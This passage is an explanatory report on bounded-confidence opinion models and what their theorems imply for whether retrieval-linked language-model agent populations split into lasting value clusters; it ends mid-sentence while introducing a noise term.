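# Bounded-confidence opinion dynamics and the splitting of AI agent populations into value clusters

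## The two models and the question about AI agents

Bounded-confidence models are mathematical models of how opinions form and settle within a group. Each agent holds a numerical opinion and moves toward another agent's opinion only if the two differ by no more than a set amount, called the confidence bound and written ε. The group usually reaches agreement if the bound is wide, but splits into clusters if it is narrow. A cluster is a set of agents with the same or nearly the same opinion, separated by a gap from all other agents. Most later work builds on two versions from around 2000, the Hegselmann–Krause (HK) model and the Deffuant–Weisbuch (DW) model.

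Researchers built these models with panels of experts, whole societies and farmers in mind. The same question now arises for language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads messages and its own stored notes and then writes or acts. Many such agents find what to read by searching for text that resembles what they are working on. If they choose their reading this way, and it shapes what they write, a population of them might split into clusters with different values, and those clusters might last.

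### From averaging to bounded confidence

The older models have no bound. In the version that usually carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974 (J. R. P. French had proposed a forerunner in 1956), every agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of agent i in round t, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. The weights are nonnegative and constant across rounds, and each agent's weights add up to 1. In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, Hegselmann and Krause (2002) give the condition for agreement, which is that after enough rounds, any two agents put some weight, directly or through other agents, on a common third agent. A group normally meets this condition if a chain of influence links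 every agent to every other. The exceptions are rather artificial, such as two agents who each fully adopt the other's opinion every round and so swap opinions forever.

This was a problem because real communities often stay divided. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson observed that a very broad class of models ended in universal agreement, and he wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the two-humped distributions that field studies of divided communities had found. Averaging with fixed weights can produce disagreement if some agents hold on to their initial opinions, or if the group consists of separate parts from the start. But Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics* that the clusters then usually depend on the network of weights rather than on the agents' initial opinions. This means the modeller builds the division into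 the model by choosing the network.

A confidence bound removes that difficulty by letting the weights depend on the opinions. In the HK model all agents update at once, and each moves to the plain average of every opinion within its bound, its own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1/|Nᵢ(t)|) · Σ xⱼ(t), summed over all j in Nᵢ(t)

The set Nᵢ(t) contains every agent j for which |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε, and |Nᵢ(t)| is the number of agents in it. Agent i gives equal weight to every agent in the set and none to the rest. As opinions change, the set's membership can change too, which alters who influences whom. Ulrich Krause, a mathematician at Bremen, formulated the rule in papers from 1997 and 2000. He and Rainer Hegselmann, a philosopher at Bayreuth, then studied it by computer simulation, largely because most standard mathematical tools cannot handle the changing weights.

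The DW model came from elsewhere. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, developed it in a European Union project on agri-environmental policy, where the practical matter was how farmers come to take up new practices. Two agents, picked at random, meet at each step. If their opinions x and x′ differ by no more than ε, both move:

x → x + μ(x′ − x)

x′ → x′ + μ(x − x′)

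If two agents' opinions differ by more than the bound, neither agent moves. Otherwise, the convergence parameter μ, which lies between 0 and 0.5, sets how far each moves toward the other. With a bound of 0.25, two agents at 0.3 and 0.5 both move to 0.4 if μ = 0.5. If μ = 0.1, they move to 0.32 and 0.48 and need more meetings to close the remaining gap. Deffuant and his co-authors found that μ mainly affects how long the population takes to settle, while the bound controls how many clusters it ends with.

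In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001) suggest that people might ignore distant opinions because of a lack of understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure. They also suggest that the bound can be read as a measure of an agent's uncertainty, so that the less certain an agent is, the wider the range of views it takes in.

HK involves no randomness, so the starting opinions fully determine the outcome, whereas a DW population can end differently depending on which agents happen to meet. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) reports that when all agents share one bound, HK stops changing after a finite number of rounds, while DW usually only approaches its resting state. DW also preserves the average opinion, because the two opinions in a meeting shift by equal amounts in opposite directions.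 HK generally does not, unless the starting opinions are symmetric around their mean.

### Six agents, worked through

Six agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and follow the HK rule with ε = 0.21. At first, each agent is within reach of only its immediate neighbours. The agent at 0 averages 0 and 0.2 and moves to 0.1. The agent at 0.2 averages 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and stays put. The table gives every round, rounded to three decimals.

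| Update | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 | Gap between agents 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.233 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.767 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.411 | 0.589 | 0.739 | 0.808 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.288 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.712 | 0.774 | 0.159 |
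| 5 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.379 | 0.621 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.243 |
| 6 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.332 |

For the first four updates, the population seems to be heading for agreement. The outer agents move inward because all their neighbours lie on one side, and the two middle agents, 3 and 4, also move closer together. The fifth update separates them. By then agent 1 has reached 0.226, which puts it within 0.21 of agent 3, at 0.420, for the first time. Agent 3 now averages its own opinion with two from below and one from above, so it moves back down to 0.379. Agent 4 moves back up by the same amount. The gap between them grows to 0.243, which is wider than the bound, so the two halves no longer influence each other. One more update brings each half to a single point.

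At the start, a chain of neighbours linked all six agents from 0 to 1. If the agents had kept these neighbours, as in DeGroot's model, they would all have converged on 0.5. They split only because agents stop influencing each other once their opinions are too far apart. In *Opinion Dynamics*, a talk at the University of Avignon, Krause (2022) uses nearly the same example, with a bound of exactly 0.2, and reports the same two clusters of three after six steps. Five or fewer agents spaced at exactly the bound reach agreement, so six is the smallest number that splits.

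Hegselmann and Krause describe the same mechanism in larger populations. Opinions at the two ends are influenced from one side only, so they move inward and form clusters, which then draw in agents from the sparsely populated stretches within their reach. In the HK model, a gap wider than ε never closes.

With a wider bound of ε = 0.45, the same six agents move instead to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after one update, and to 0.375, 0.44, 0.5, 0.5, 0.56 and 0.625 after two. All six are then within 0.45 of each other, so the third update moves them all to 0.5.

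Under the DW rule, with ε = 0.21 and μ = 0.5, the chain breaks even sooner. If the agents at 0.4 and 0.6 meet first, both move to 0.5, which leaves them 0.3 away from the nearest agent on either side. The same gap opens whichever neighbours meet first. The six agents end up in three or four clusters, depending on the order of the meetings. A group this small exaggerates the role of chance, but the example shows that the two models can produce different results from the same starting opinions.

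### Counting clusters

Outcomes are usually named by the number of major clusters. Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, call one major cluster consensus, exactly two polarization, and three or more fragmentation. To identify major clusters, they sort the opinions from lowest to highest, start a new cluster whenever an opinion lies more than 0.1 above the first member of the current one, and discard any cluster with less than a tenth of the population. They acknowledge that such cut-offs are partly arbitrary. Their opinion scale runs from −1 to 1, so a bound of 0.4 in their paper must be halved to 0.2 before comparing it with bounds on a scale from 0 to 1.

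Polarization in this sense does not imply extremity or hostility. In their review *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report that most researchers define maximum polarization as two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale, and that there is no accepted way to rank intermediate cases. The six agents illustrate the difficulty. They split into two groups, but their standard deviation falls from 0.34 at the start to 0.17 at the end, so they have grown more alike by that measure.

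A bare count also treats a tiny splinter group like half the population. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, therefore use an effective number of clusters:

C = (Σc)² / Σc²

where c is the size of each cluster. Suppose 100 agents form one cluster of 80 and another of 20. Then C = 100² / (80² + 20²) = 10,000 / 6,800, or about 1.47. Two clusters of 50 would give exactly 2, and a single cluster gives 1. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in an election. Its inverse is the probability that two agents drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to the same cluster.

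The number doesn't measure how far apart the clusters are. Papers also often report its average over many simulation runs, and an average of 1.5 may mean that every run ended with one large and one small cluster, or that half the runs ended in consensus and half in an even split.

### How language-model agents come to influence one another

The simplest channel is a message that one agent writes and another receives in its prompt. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), early multi-agent systems mostly worked this way, with a separate memory for each agent. Later ones added stores that all agents can read, such as shared documents or a common database of notes. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) distinguishes private memory, central memory and mixtures in which agents keep some notes to themselves and share summaries of the rest. An agent can influence another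 it never exchanges messages with by leaving a note in a shared store, perhaps weeks before the other reads it. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the choice of which notes become shared, lasting and "behavior-shaping" as a distinct governance problem.

A large store will not fit into a prompt, so a retrieval step has to select from it. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), the most common method turns the agent's current query and every stored note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the notes by how closely each note's list points in the same direction as the query's. Another survey, *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), describes shared memory for groups of agents similarly.

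Several agents might advise on whether an employee should report a colleague's misconduct. One of them, inclined toward loyalty, searches the shared store with a query that already leans that way. It retrieves notes that lean the same way, including some of its own, then writes its advice and adds it to the store, where other agents can find it. In the models' terms, the agent has given positive weight to the agents that wrote the retrieved notes and zero weight to all others. These weights will change as its view changes, as they do in HK but not in DeGroot.

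The resemblance has limits, though. Retrieval systems measure the similarity of texts, so two notes on the same dilemma may count as similar even if they recommend opposite things. Many systems also return a fixed number of notes even when the closest ones are distant, so they do not apply a confidence bound. A language model also does not necessarily average what it reads. It may copy the last note, argue against it, or drift back to its default stance, the position it tends to return to on a topic regardless of the one it was assigned. Experiments are needed to test whether such agents move toward nearby views and disregard distant ones.

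### Selective exposure and selective influence

The shared store example conflates selective exposure with selective influence. Under selective exposure, agents hear similar agents more often, either by choice or because an algorithm arranges it. Under selective influence, agents hear distant views but give them less weight. A confidence bound is the extreme case of selective influence, where the weight drops to zero at a distance of ε.

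The literature does not strictly separate the two. Weisbuch and his co-authors justify their threshold by saying that agents with distant opinions do not bother to discuss, and Zheng and Porter liken the bound to people's habit of seeking out agreeable information. Both descriptions sound like exposure. *Selection and Influence in Cultural Dynamics* (Kempe, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2013) uses "selection" for the tendency to be affected most by those who are already similar, which covers either. The distinction makes no difference in the basic equations, because an opinion that an agent never hears and one that it hears and ignores both have a weight of zero.

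Other models set the chance that two agents meet separately from the confidence bound. Sîrbu and her co-authors keep the confidence bound of the DW model and add a parameter that makes meetings between similar agents more likely. In *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities*, Thompsky, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the bound fixed, but two agents become more likely to meet again each time they compromise and less likely each time they do not. Whether a model changes who meets or how agents respond can determine the outcome. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012), homophily (the tendency of similar agents to be connected) does not polarize a population by itself. Agents must also interpret what they hear in favour of what they already believe.

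Observation alone may fail to tell the two apart because they can produce the same average movement. Let p be the chance that an agent hears a particular other agent in a given round, and w the fraction of the distance between them that it moves when it does. Its average movement per round is then p · w times that distance. Suppose one agent is at 0.3 and another is at 0.7. If the first hears the second in one round out of ten and moves halfway each time, it moves 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02 per round on average. If it hears the second in every round but moves only a twentieth of the way, it also moves 0.02 per round.

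Removing the filter makes an agent of the first kind move by 0.2 in a single round but doesn't change how an agent of the second kind behaves. This difference matters in practice for language-model agents, because exposure depends largely on the retrieval or recommendation software, which an engineer can change, while influence depends on how the model responds to its prompt. A few stray messages from the other side may bring two clusters together if filtering alone keeps them apart, but opening the store to everyone could leave the clusters where they were if the agents themselves discount distant views.

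### What would count as a value cluster

The models represent opinions as numbers, and it is not obvious how to express a value as a number. Starnini and colleagues note that researchers often represent individual values in the same way as opinions, using yes-or-no answers, five-point or eleven-point survey scales, or a continuous range. To place an agent on such a scale, an experimenter has to choose a question, such as how often a user's privacy should give way to public safety, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The experimenter then asks the agent the question several times in different wordings and averages the answers.

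This assumes that intermediate positions are meaningful. Lorenz restricts these models to issues where a compromise in the middle is always possible, such as prices, tax rates and economic forecasts. The trade-off between privacy and safety may be such an issue. An absolute refusal to deceive has no halfway point. A yes-or-no scale describes such values better, but the averaging rules no longer apply directly.

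Most agents also hold more than one value, so the result depends on how one measures distance. Suppose two agents are both at 0.3 on privacy but at 0.2 and 0.9 on honesty. The straight-line distance between them is 0.7, while the average difference per value is 0.35. With a bound of 0.4, they ignore each other under the first measure and influence each other under the second.

Given a scale, evidence for a value cluster has three parts. The first is a gap between groups. Agents in different groups must differ by clearly more than agents in the same group do, and by more than a single agent's answers vary when the question is reworded. If a population is spread evenly along the scale, dividing it at the midpoint does not show that it contains two clusters.

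The groups must also persist while the agents go on interacting. Weisbuch and his co-authors ran a DW population of 192 agents with a bound of 0.2 and 8 with a bound of 0.4. For a time there were two large clusters, near 0.35 and 0.75, and the 8 agents with the wider bound moved around between them. After about 12,000 meetings only one cluster remained, so an observer who stopped early would have wrongly reported a lasting division. Persistence has a further meaning for language-model agents, because an operator can clear an agent's memory or replace the underlying model, and a cluster that exists only in one long conversation disappears when the conversation ends.

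Finally, the groups must behave differently. An agent may state one position in a questionnaire and act on another, so the experimenter has to give both groups the same task and see whether their choices differ. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) gives each agent an opinion and an action, which influence each other. In one simulation with ten agents, both opinions and actions split into several clusters. For language models, the link between opinion and action has to be tested by experiment.

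Even if a population meets all three criteria, something other than filtering may have caused its clusters. If half the agents run on one language model and half on another, or if their personas (the prompt descriptions of whom to play and what to believe) differ, there will be a gap between groups before the agents interact. To attribute the clusters to similarity-based filtering, one has to run the same agents from the same starting positions without the filter, and find that they end up closer together than they did with it.

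## What the mathematics proves about how many clusters form

The simplest population to analyse is an undisturbed one, in which all agents share one confidence bound, nobody joins or leaves, and opinions change only through the update rule. For this case, mathematicians have proved that opinions in the HK model always stop changing eventually and that, when opinions lie on a single scale, two groups never rejoin once a gap wider than ε separates them. They have proved much less about how many groups form, and most published counts come from computation.

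### Order, gaps and stopping

HK agents on a single scale never overtake one another. Each agent moves to the average of all opinions within ε of its own, so the higher of two agents has the same window as the lower one, shifted upward. This shift can only drop opinions from the bottom of the window and add opinions at the top, so the higher agent's average is never below the lower agent's. The two may meet, and if they do, they move together from then on.

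Gaps wider than the confidence bound are permanent for a similar reason. Suppose the bound is 0.2 and two neighbouring agents sit at 0.3 and 0.6 with nobody in between. An agent at or below 0.3 averages only opinions at or below 0.3, so it cannot move above 0.3. Likewise, no agent at or above 0.6 can move below 0.6. The gap is therefore at least as wide in the next round, and the same argument applies to every later round, so the two sides develop as separate populations. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (Kurz, 2025) points out that a population therefore reaches consensus if and only if no such gap ever opens.

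HK also comes to a complete stop. The lowest opinion can never fall, since an average is never smaller than the smallest number in it, and it cannot rise past the top of the scale, so it approaches some limit L. Consider the group of all agents whose opinions approach L, and the next agent above them. If that agent stayed within ε of the group forever, it would repeatedly pull the group's highest member a fixed distance above L, so that member could not be approaching L. A gap wider than ε must therefore eventually open above the group. Once the group's members are within ε of one another, they all average the same opinions and move to the same point in a single round. The same argument then applies to the remaining agents, and with n agents it repeats at most n times. Bernardo and colleagues credit a 2001 paper by Dittmer with the first proof that HK stops in finite time.

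The DW model differs slightly in that its agents can overtake one another. If an agent at 0.1 compromises with one at 0.3, it may land at 0.2 and pass a third agent at 0.15. Gaps wider than ε are still permanent, because every compromise lands between two agents on the same side. Lorenz reports that the process always converges when all agents share one bound, and that in the limit any two agents either agree or differ by more than ε. Part of the reason is that each compromise across a distance d lowers the sum of squared opinions by 2μ(1 − μ)d². That sum cannot fall below zero, so only finitely many compromises can span more than any given positive distance, such as 0.01.

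However, DW agents can converge without ever reaching exact agreement. Three agents at 0, 0 and 0.1 could agree only at their average, which is a third of 0.1. With μ = 0.5, they can reach fractions of 0.1 such as a half, a quarter and three eighths, but repeated halving never gives exactly a third.

### How long HK can take

The proof above does not estimate the stopping time. According to Kurz, work by Bhattacharyya and co-authors, among others, shows that n agents stop in fewer than 4n(n² + 1) rounds, whatever their starting opinions and confidence bound. Wedin and Hegarty constructed starting positions from which the number of rounds grows in proportion to n². It is unknown whether the worst case is closer to n² or n³. Kurz computed it exactly for small populations: 5 rounds for four agents, 7 for five, 9 for six and 12 for seven, for which the general formula gives a limit of 1,400.

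A different formula, which Bernardo and colleagues give, takes the initial range of opinions into account. If v is the distance between the highest and lowest opinion at the start, HK stops within

2(n − 1 + ⌈2n²v/ε⌉)

rounds, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For 50 agents spread over the whole scale from 0 to 1 with a bound of 0.25, that comes to 40,098. In a simulation that Krause shows, 50 agents with this bound and random starting opinions agreed after 6. The worst-case bounds guarantee an end, but they are useless for predicting when a particular population will get there.

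Some of this work relies on a quantity that researchers call the energy of the population. Each pair of agents contributes the square of the distance between them if that distance is at most ε, and ε² otherwise:

E = Σ min(|xᵢ − xⱼ|², ε²), summed over all pairs

In every HK round, E falls by at least twice the sum of the squared distances that the agents move. E starts at no more than ε² times the number of pairs and cannot become negative, so the agents cannot keep making large moves. For the six agents of the earlier example, E falls from 0.64 to 0.40, and all of the remaining 0.40 comes from the nine pairs that ended up in different clusters.

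### How many clusters to expect

Final clusters are more than ε apart, so there are fewer than v/ε + 1 of them. If opinions range from 0 to 1 (v = 1) and the confidence bound ε is 0.2, at most five clusters can form.

Kurz also asked how many clusters an HK population can form if its agents start in a chain, each within ε of the next. Populations of up to four agents always reach consensus. Five or six agents can form up to two clusters, seven or eight up to three, and nine or ten up to four. He conjectures that for large populations the maximum approaches half the number of agents. In one of his examples, seven agents start at 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, with ε = 1. The pairs at 0 and 4 pull the agents at 1 and 3 outward to 0.75 and 3.25, which leaves the agent at 2 permanently isolated.

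Most studies instead start with a large population spread evenly over the scale. For DW, Deffuant and his co-authors found that the number of major clusters is roughly 1/(2ε), rounded down. Intuitively, a cluster draws in agents from up to ε on either side, so it takes up about 2ε of the scale.

Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner made this more precise by treating the population as infinite. They replaced individual agents with a density P(x), the concentration of agents at each opinion x. With μ = 0.5, the density changes as follows:

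∂P(x)/∂t = 4 ∫ P(y) P(2x − y) dy − 2 P(x) ∫ P(y) dy

The first integral covers all y within ε/2 of x and represents agents arriving at x, since an agent at y and a partner at 2x − y meet halfway at x. The second integral covers all y within ε of x and represents agents leaving x because they compromise with someone else.

Lorenz recounts a proof that the whole population gathers at its average opinion if ε is at least 0.5. For narrower bounds, numerical solutions show a sequence of changes, or bifurcations. Below 0.5, two small clusters appear at the ends of the scale, and at about 0.27 the large central cluster splits in two. At a still narrower bound, a new central cluster appears and the sequence starts over, in ever shorter intervals of ε. Each repetition adds two major clusters as 1/(2ε) increases by about 2.155, which works out at one major cluster for every 2.155ε of the scale. When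 Lorenz wrote in 2007, nobody had proved this constant or that the pattern keeps repeating.

The model regularly produces these small clusters. Agents near the ends of the opinion range have few others within ε of them, and by the time some of them first meet one, most of the population has moved to the centre, more than ε away. In a simulation with few agents, a minor cluster may consist of one agent or not form at all, and Deffuant, Weisbuch and their co-authors left single agents out of their cluster counts.

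Minor clusters also explain why sources disagree about the bound at which DW reaches consensus. *Dynamical phase transitions in Hegselmann-Krause model of opinion dynamics and consensus* (2014) gives about 0.5, above which every agent joins. Sources that count only major clusters give about 0.27, where the central cluster splits. Zheng and Porter, who ignore clusters with less than a tenth of the population, expect consensus above 0.25 once their scale is converted, in line with the rough rule. At a bound of 0.3, most of a DW population therefore agrees, but a few agents with extreme opinions stay permanently too far from the rest to be influenced. The 0.5 threshold is the relevant one for someone worried about a small group of AI agents with unusual values.

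HK populations reach consensus at narrower bounds and, in Lorenz's calculations, leave no minor clusters. He puts the consensus threshold at about 0.19 and cites another calculation that gives 0.22. In network simulations, Molignini (2025, *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks*) found that the threshold settles near 0.2 as the population grows.

### The 2R conjecture

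HK clusters stay separate if they are slightly more than ε apart, but populations that start out evenly spread tend to form clusters about 2ε apart. Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis studied this pattern, known as the 2R conjecture because R is another symbol for the bound. In Bernardo and colleagues' version, neighbouring clusters end up about 2.2ε apart, and their number is v/(2.2ε), rounded up, where v is the range of initial opinions. For a range of 1, the formula gives five clusters with a bound of 0.1 and three with a bound of 0.2, although large populations usually reach consensus at 0.2. Numerical tests suggest that the formula may give only an upper limit, and the conjecture remains unproved.

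Agents in the middle account for the factor of two. Suppose 50 agents are at 0, 50 are at 1.5ε, and one is at 0.75ε. The two large groups are too far apart to hear each other, but both hear the agent in the middle, and it hears both. In each round it shortens the distance between the groups by one fifty-first. After 21 rounds they are within ε of each other, and in the next round all 101 agents agree. If the groups had been more than 2ε apart, no agent could have heard both. When one group is larger, the middle agent drifts toward it and may stop hearing the smaller one. If the smaller group has m agents and the larger has M, the middle agent can keep hearing both only if they are at most about (1 + m/M)ε apart.

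A few agents in the middle can slowly undo a split that looks finished. In *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, Lorenz (2006) lowered the confidence bound step by step and saw consensus give way to two clusters, as expected, but then return over a range of even lower bounds. At those bounds, a tiny central cluster gradually drew the two large ones together. The longest run in his later survey took 21,431 rounds.

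### When a wider bound destroys agreement

Raising ε, which makes agents more tolerant, does not always make it easier for them to agree. *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (Hegselmann, 2023) describes the transitions as ε changes as "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". It corrects Hegselmann and Krause's 2002 description of a smooth passage from many clusters to one.

Krause gives an example, found by Malte Sieveking, that shows the effect with only five agents. They start at 0, 0.18, 0.36, 0.68 and 1, and reach consensus with a bound of 0.32 but not with a bound of 0.36. The table shows both cases over time, rounded to three decimals.

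| Bound | Update | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Gap between agents 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Start | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.32 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.407 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.273 |
| 0.32 | 2 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.339 | 0.642 | 0.76 | 0.303 |
| 0.32 | 3 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.358 | 0.580 | 0.701 | 0.222 |
| 0.32 | 4 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.433 | 0.641 | 0.067 |
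| 0.32 | 5 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.305 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.375 |
| 0.36 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.538 |

Agent 3 connects the two sides. With a bound of 0.32, it hears one agent below it and one above, and it moves up to 0.407. With the wider bound, it also hears agent 1, so it now hears two agents below it and one above, and it moves down to 0.305 instead. This leaves it 0.375 away from agent 4, just out of range. With a bound of 0.375 or more, agents 3 and 4 stay within range of each other and all five agree again.

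Molignini (2025), in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, and Kurz both proved that for any given starting opinions, the possible values of ε fall into finitely many intervals, and that all values within one interval produce exactly the same process. A computer can list every interval if it works with exact fractions. Ordinary computer arithmetic makes 0.68 − 0.36 very slightly larger than 0.32, an error that would cut the link between agents 3 and 4 at the start and turn the consensus in the table into a split. A small change in ε can also have larger effects than in this example. Kurz mentions cases found by Hegselmann in which a slight increase turned one cluster into three.

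Adding connections, like widening the bound, can prevent consensus. In Molignini's network simulations, where agents hear only those they are linked to, populations with more links sometimes failed to reach consensus when populations with fewer links did. An engineer who gradually loosens a similarity filter among AI agents cannot assume that every step will bring the agents closer together, even if they follow the HK rule perfectly.

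### Several values at once

Values rarely fit on one scale. An agent with positions on privacy, honesty and safety is a point in three-dimensional space, and the HK rule moves it to the average position of all agents within ε. Krause reports that such a population still settles into clusters after finitely many rounds, in any number of dimensions. The energy also still falls in every round. But the known upper bound on the stopping time is far weaker than in one dimension. Kurz cites a bound proportional to n¹⁰d² for n agents and d dimensions.

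In a plane, order preservation has no direct counterpart, because the points have no single order. More importantly, a gap wider than ε can close, whereas on a single scale an agent that starts out of everyone's range stays alone forever. Suppose ε is 1, eight agents form a regular octagon, each 1.2 from the centre, and a ninth agent sits at the centre. Neighbours on the ring are 0.92 apart, so they influence each other, but the ninth agent is out of range. Each ring agent moves to the average of its own position and those of its two neighbours, which shrinks the ring's radius to 0.97 after one round. The ninth agent is then within range, and after four rounds all nine agents hold the same position.

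Two groups still stay apart permanently if a straight strip wider than ε (or a slab, in three or more dimensions) divides them, because each group then stays within the region its own members span. This condition is stricter than every member of one group being far from every member of the other, which is not enough to show that the groups will remain apart.

The outcome also depends on how one measures distance, as it did for the two agents who differed on privacy and honesty, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one measure over another. If distance is the largest single difference, one serious disagreement is enough to end contact between two agents, while if it is the sum of the differences, many small disagreements can also end contact. Lorenz notes that researchers do not understand well how the measure interacts with the shape of the space of possible opinions. In a square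 space, for example, clusters form a grid, whereas a circular space has no corners where clusters could collect, which can help consensus.

Adding independent values makes agreement harder. Two agents with random positions on a scale from 0 to 1 are within 0.2 of each other 36% of the time. With five independent values, they are that close on all five only 0.6% of the time. In the simulations that Lorenz reviews, the consensus threshold rises with the number of independent issues in both the HK and DW models. When each agent's opinion was instead a way of dividing a fixed sum among several projects, adding projects lowered the threshold, but only to a certain level.

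Which of these cases applies to an agent's values may depend on the questionnaire. An agent that rates privacy, honesty and safety separately can give all three high scores, but one that has to divide 100 points among them can raise one score only by lowering another.

### Applying the theorems to real agents

The theorems apply only to agents that follow the rule exactly. Some of the conditions for consensus are easy to check. If all HK agents start within ε of one another, they agree after one round, so copies of one language model whose initial answers are this close could not split under HK. Bernardo and colleagues cite a weaker sufficient condition, that every agent initially hears more than half of the population, including itself. The 101 agents above just meet this condition, since each member of the two large groups hears 51.

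Researchers can also use the theorems to show that a population does not follow the rule. On a single scale, no HK agent moves outside the initial range of opinions, passes another agent or crosses a gap wider than ε. If some language-model agents end a discussion with more extreme opinions than any of them held at the start, averaging alone cannot be the cause, whatever the confidence bound.

Reasoning backwards from clusters to a bound is much harder. The five agents in the table agree with a bound of 0.32 but split with a bound of 0.36, so a split does not show that a population is less tolerant than one that agreed. Measurement error adds to the problem. Kurz considered four agents whose opinions are known only to lie within 0.1 of 2, 3, 4 and 5, with a bound somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. These agents could form anywhere from one to four clusters. He adds that larger populations or more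 exact measurements narrow the possibilities, but scores derived from a language model's answers may well be less precise than the measurements in his example.

Cluster counts such as 1/(2ε) also assume that starting opinions are evenly spread. Nearly all the studies Lorenz reviewed started that way, and he names the effect of other starting distributions as the most important open analytical problem. Agents that share a language model, however, may well start bunched around a few answers.

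Clusters stay separate permanently only if distant agents have exactly no influence on each other. Suppose that each of 100 agents gives every agent a weight of at least 0.0001 in every round, however far apart their opinions are. An inequality that Bernardo and colleagues state for all averaging models then implies that the range of opinions shrinks by at least 1% per round, so it halves within 69 rounds and keeps shrinking toward zero. Agents that heavily discount distant views can look divided for a long time, but even this small influence eventually brings them together if they update only by averaging.

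## Whether clusters last when the population is disturbed

A gap wider than ε is permanent only if nothing except the update rule changes anyone's opinion. Few real populations meet this condition. Operators add and replace AI agents, and a language model may answer the same question slightly differently each time. Small disturbances like these can merge clusters that had stopped moving, though some clusters stay separate because an outside influence keeps pulling them apart.

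### One added agent

Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity (Extended version)*, studied what happens when one extra agent joins a settled HK population. The population settles again, the extra agent leaves, and the disturbance is the total distance that the others have moved. A pattern of clusters is stable if this total shrinks to zero as the extra agent's weight does, wherever it starts. They proved that a pattern is stable if every two clusters are more than

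ε(1 + m/M)

apart, where m and M are the numbers of agents in the smaller and the larger cluster. It is unstable if any two clusters are closer than that. Two equal clusters therefore need a distance of 2ε, while a cluster of 20 needs only 1.25ε from a cluster of 80.

As shown earlier, an agent in the middle can keep hearing both clusters up to this distance. If the clusters are farther apart, the extra agent at most joins one of them, and that cluster hardly moves. If they are closer, an agent of any weight in the right place merges them, but a lighter agent takes longer.

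The two groups of three in the earlier six-agent example fail this test. They ended 0.332 apart, but with a bound of 0.21, equal groups must be 0.42 apart to pass. Suppose a seventh agent joins at 0.5. Each group then averages its three opinions with the newcomer's, so the group's distance from 0.5 shrinks by a quarter in every round. The groups move to 0.375 and 0.625, then to 0.407 and 0.593. They are now within 0.21 of each other, and the next update brings all seven agents to 0.5.

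The newcomer can merge the two groups only if it lands between about 0.456 and 0.544, where it hears both. At 0.45 it would hear only the lower group and pull that group up to 0.363, and the split would remain. Larger groups take longer to merge. If each group had 1,000 agents and the groups started 1.5ε apart, one agent in the middle would need 406 rounds to bring them within range of each other.

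Unstable splits seem to be more common in small populations. Blondel and his co-authors drew starting opinions from the same uneven distribution for 501 agents and for 5,001. The smaller population ended in clusters of 152 and 349 agents, 1.399ε apart, just short of the 1.436ε needed for stability. The larger one also formed two clusters at first, but a few agents remained between them and pulled them together. They conjecture that the chance of reaching a stable pattern approaches 1 as the population grows, if the starting opinions come from a smooth distribution without gaps. A team of a few dozen AI agents following the HK rule could therefore easily split in a way that one newcomer would undo.

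The theorem covers only a single light agent. Many newcomers arriving on the same side of a stable cluster could still move it a long way, since each shifts it slightly. *Convergence, stability and robustness of multidimensional opinion dynamics in continuous time* (2015) applies the added-agent test to opinions with several dimensions.

### Random changes of opinion

Clusters can also merge without a newcomer if opinions fluctuate at random. Su, Chen and Hong (2015), in *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, added a random term ξ to the HK rule:

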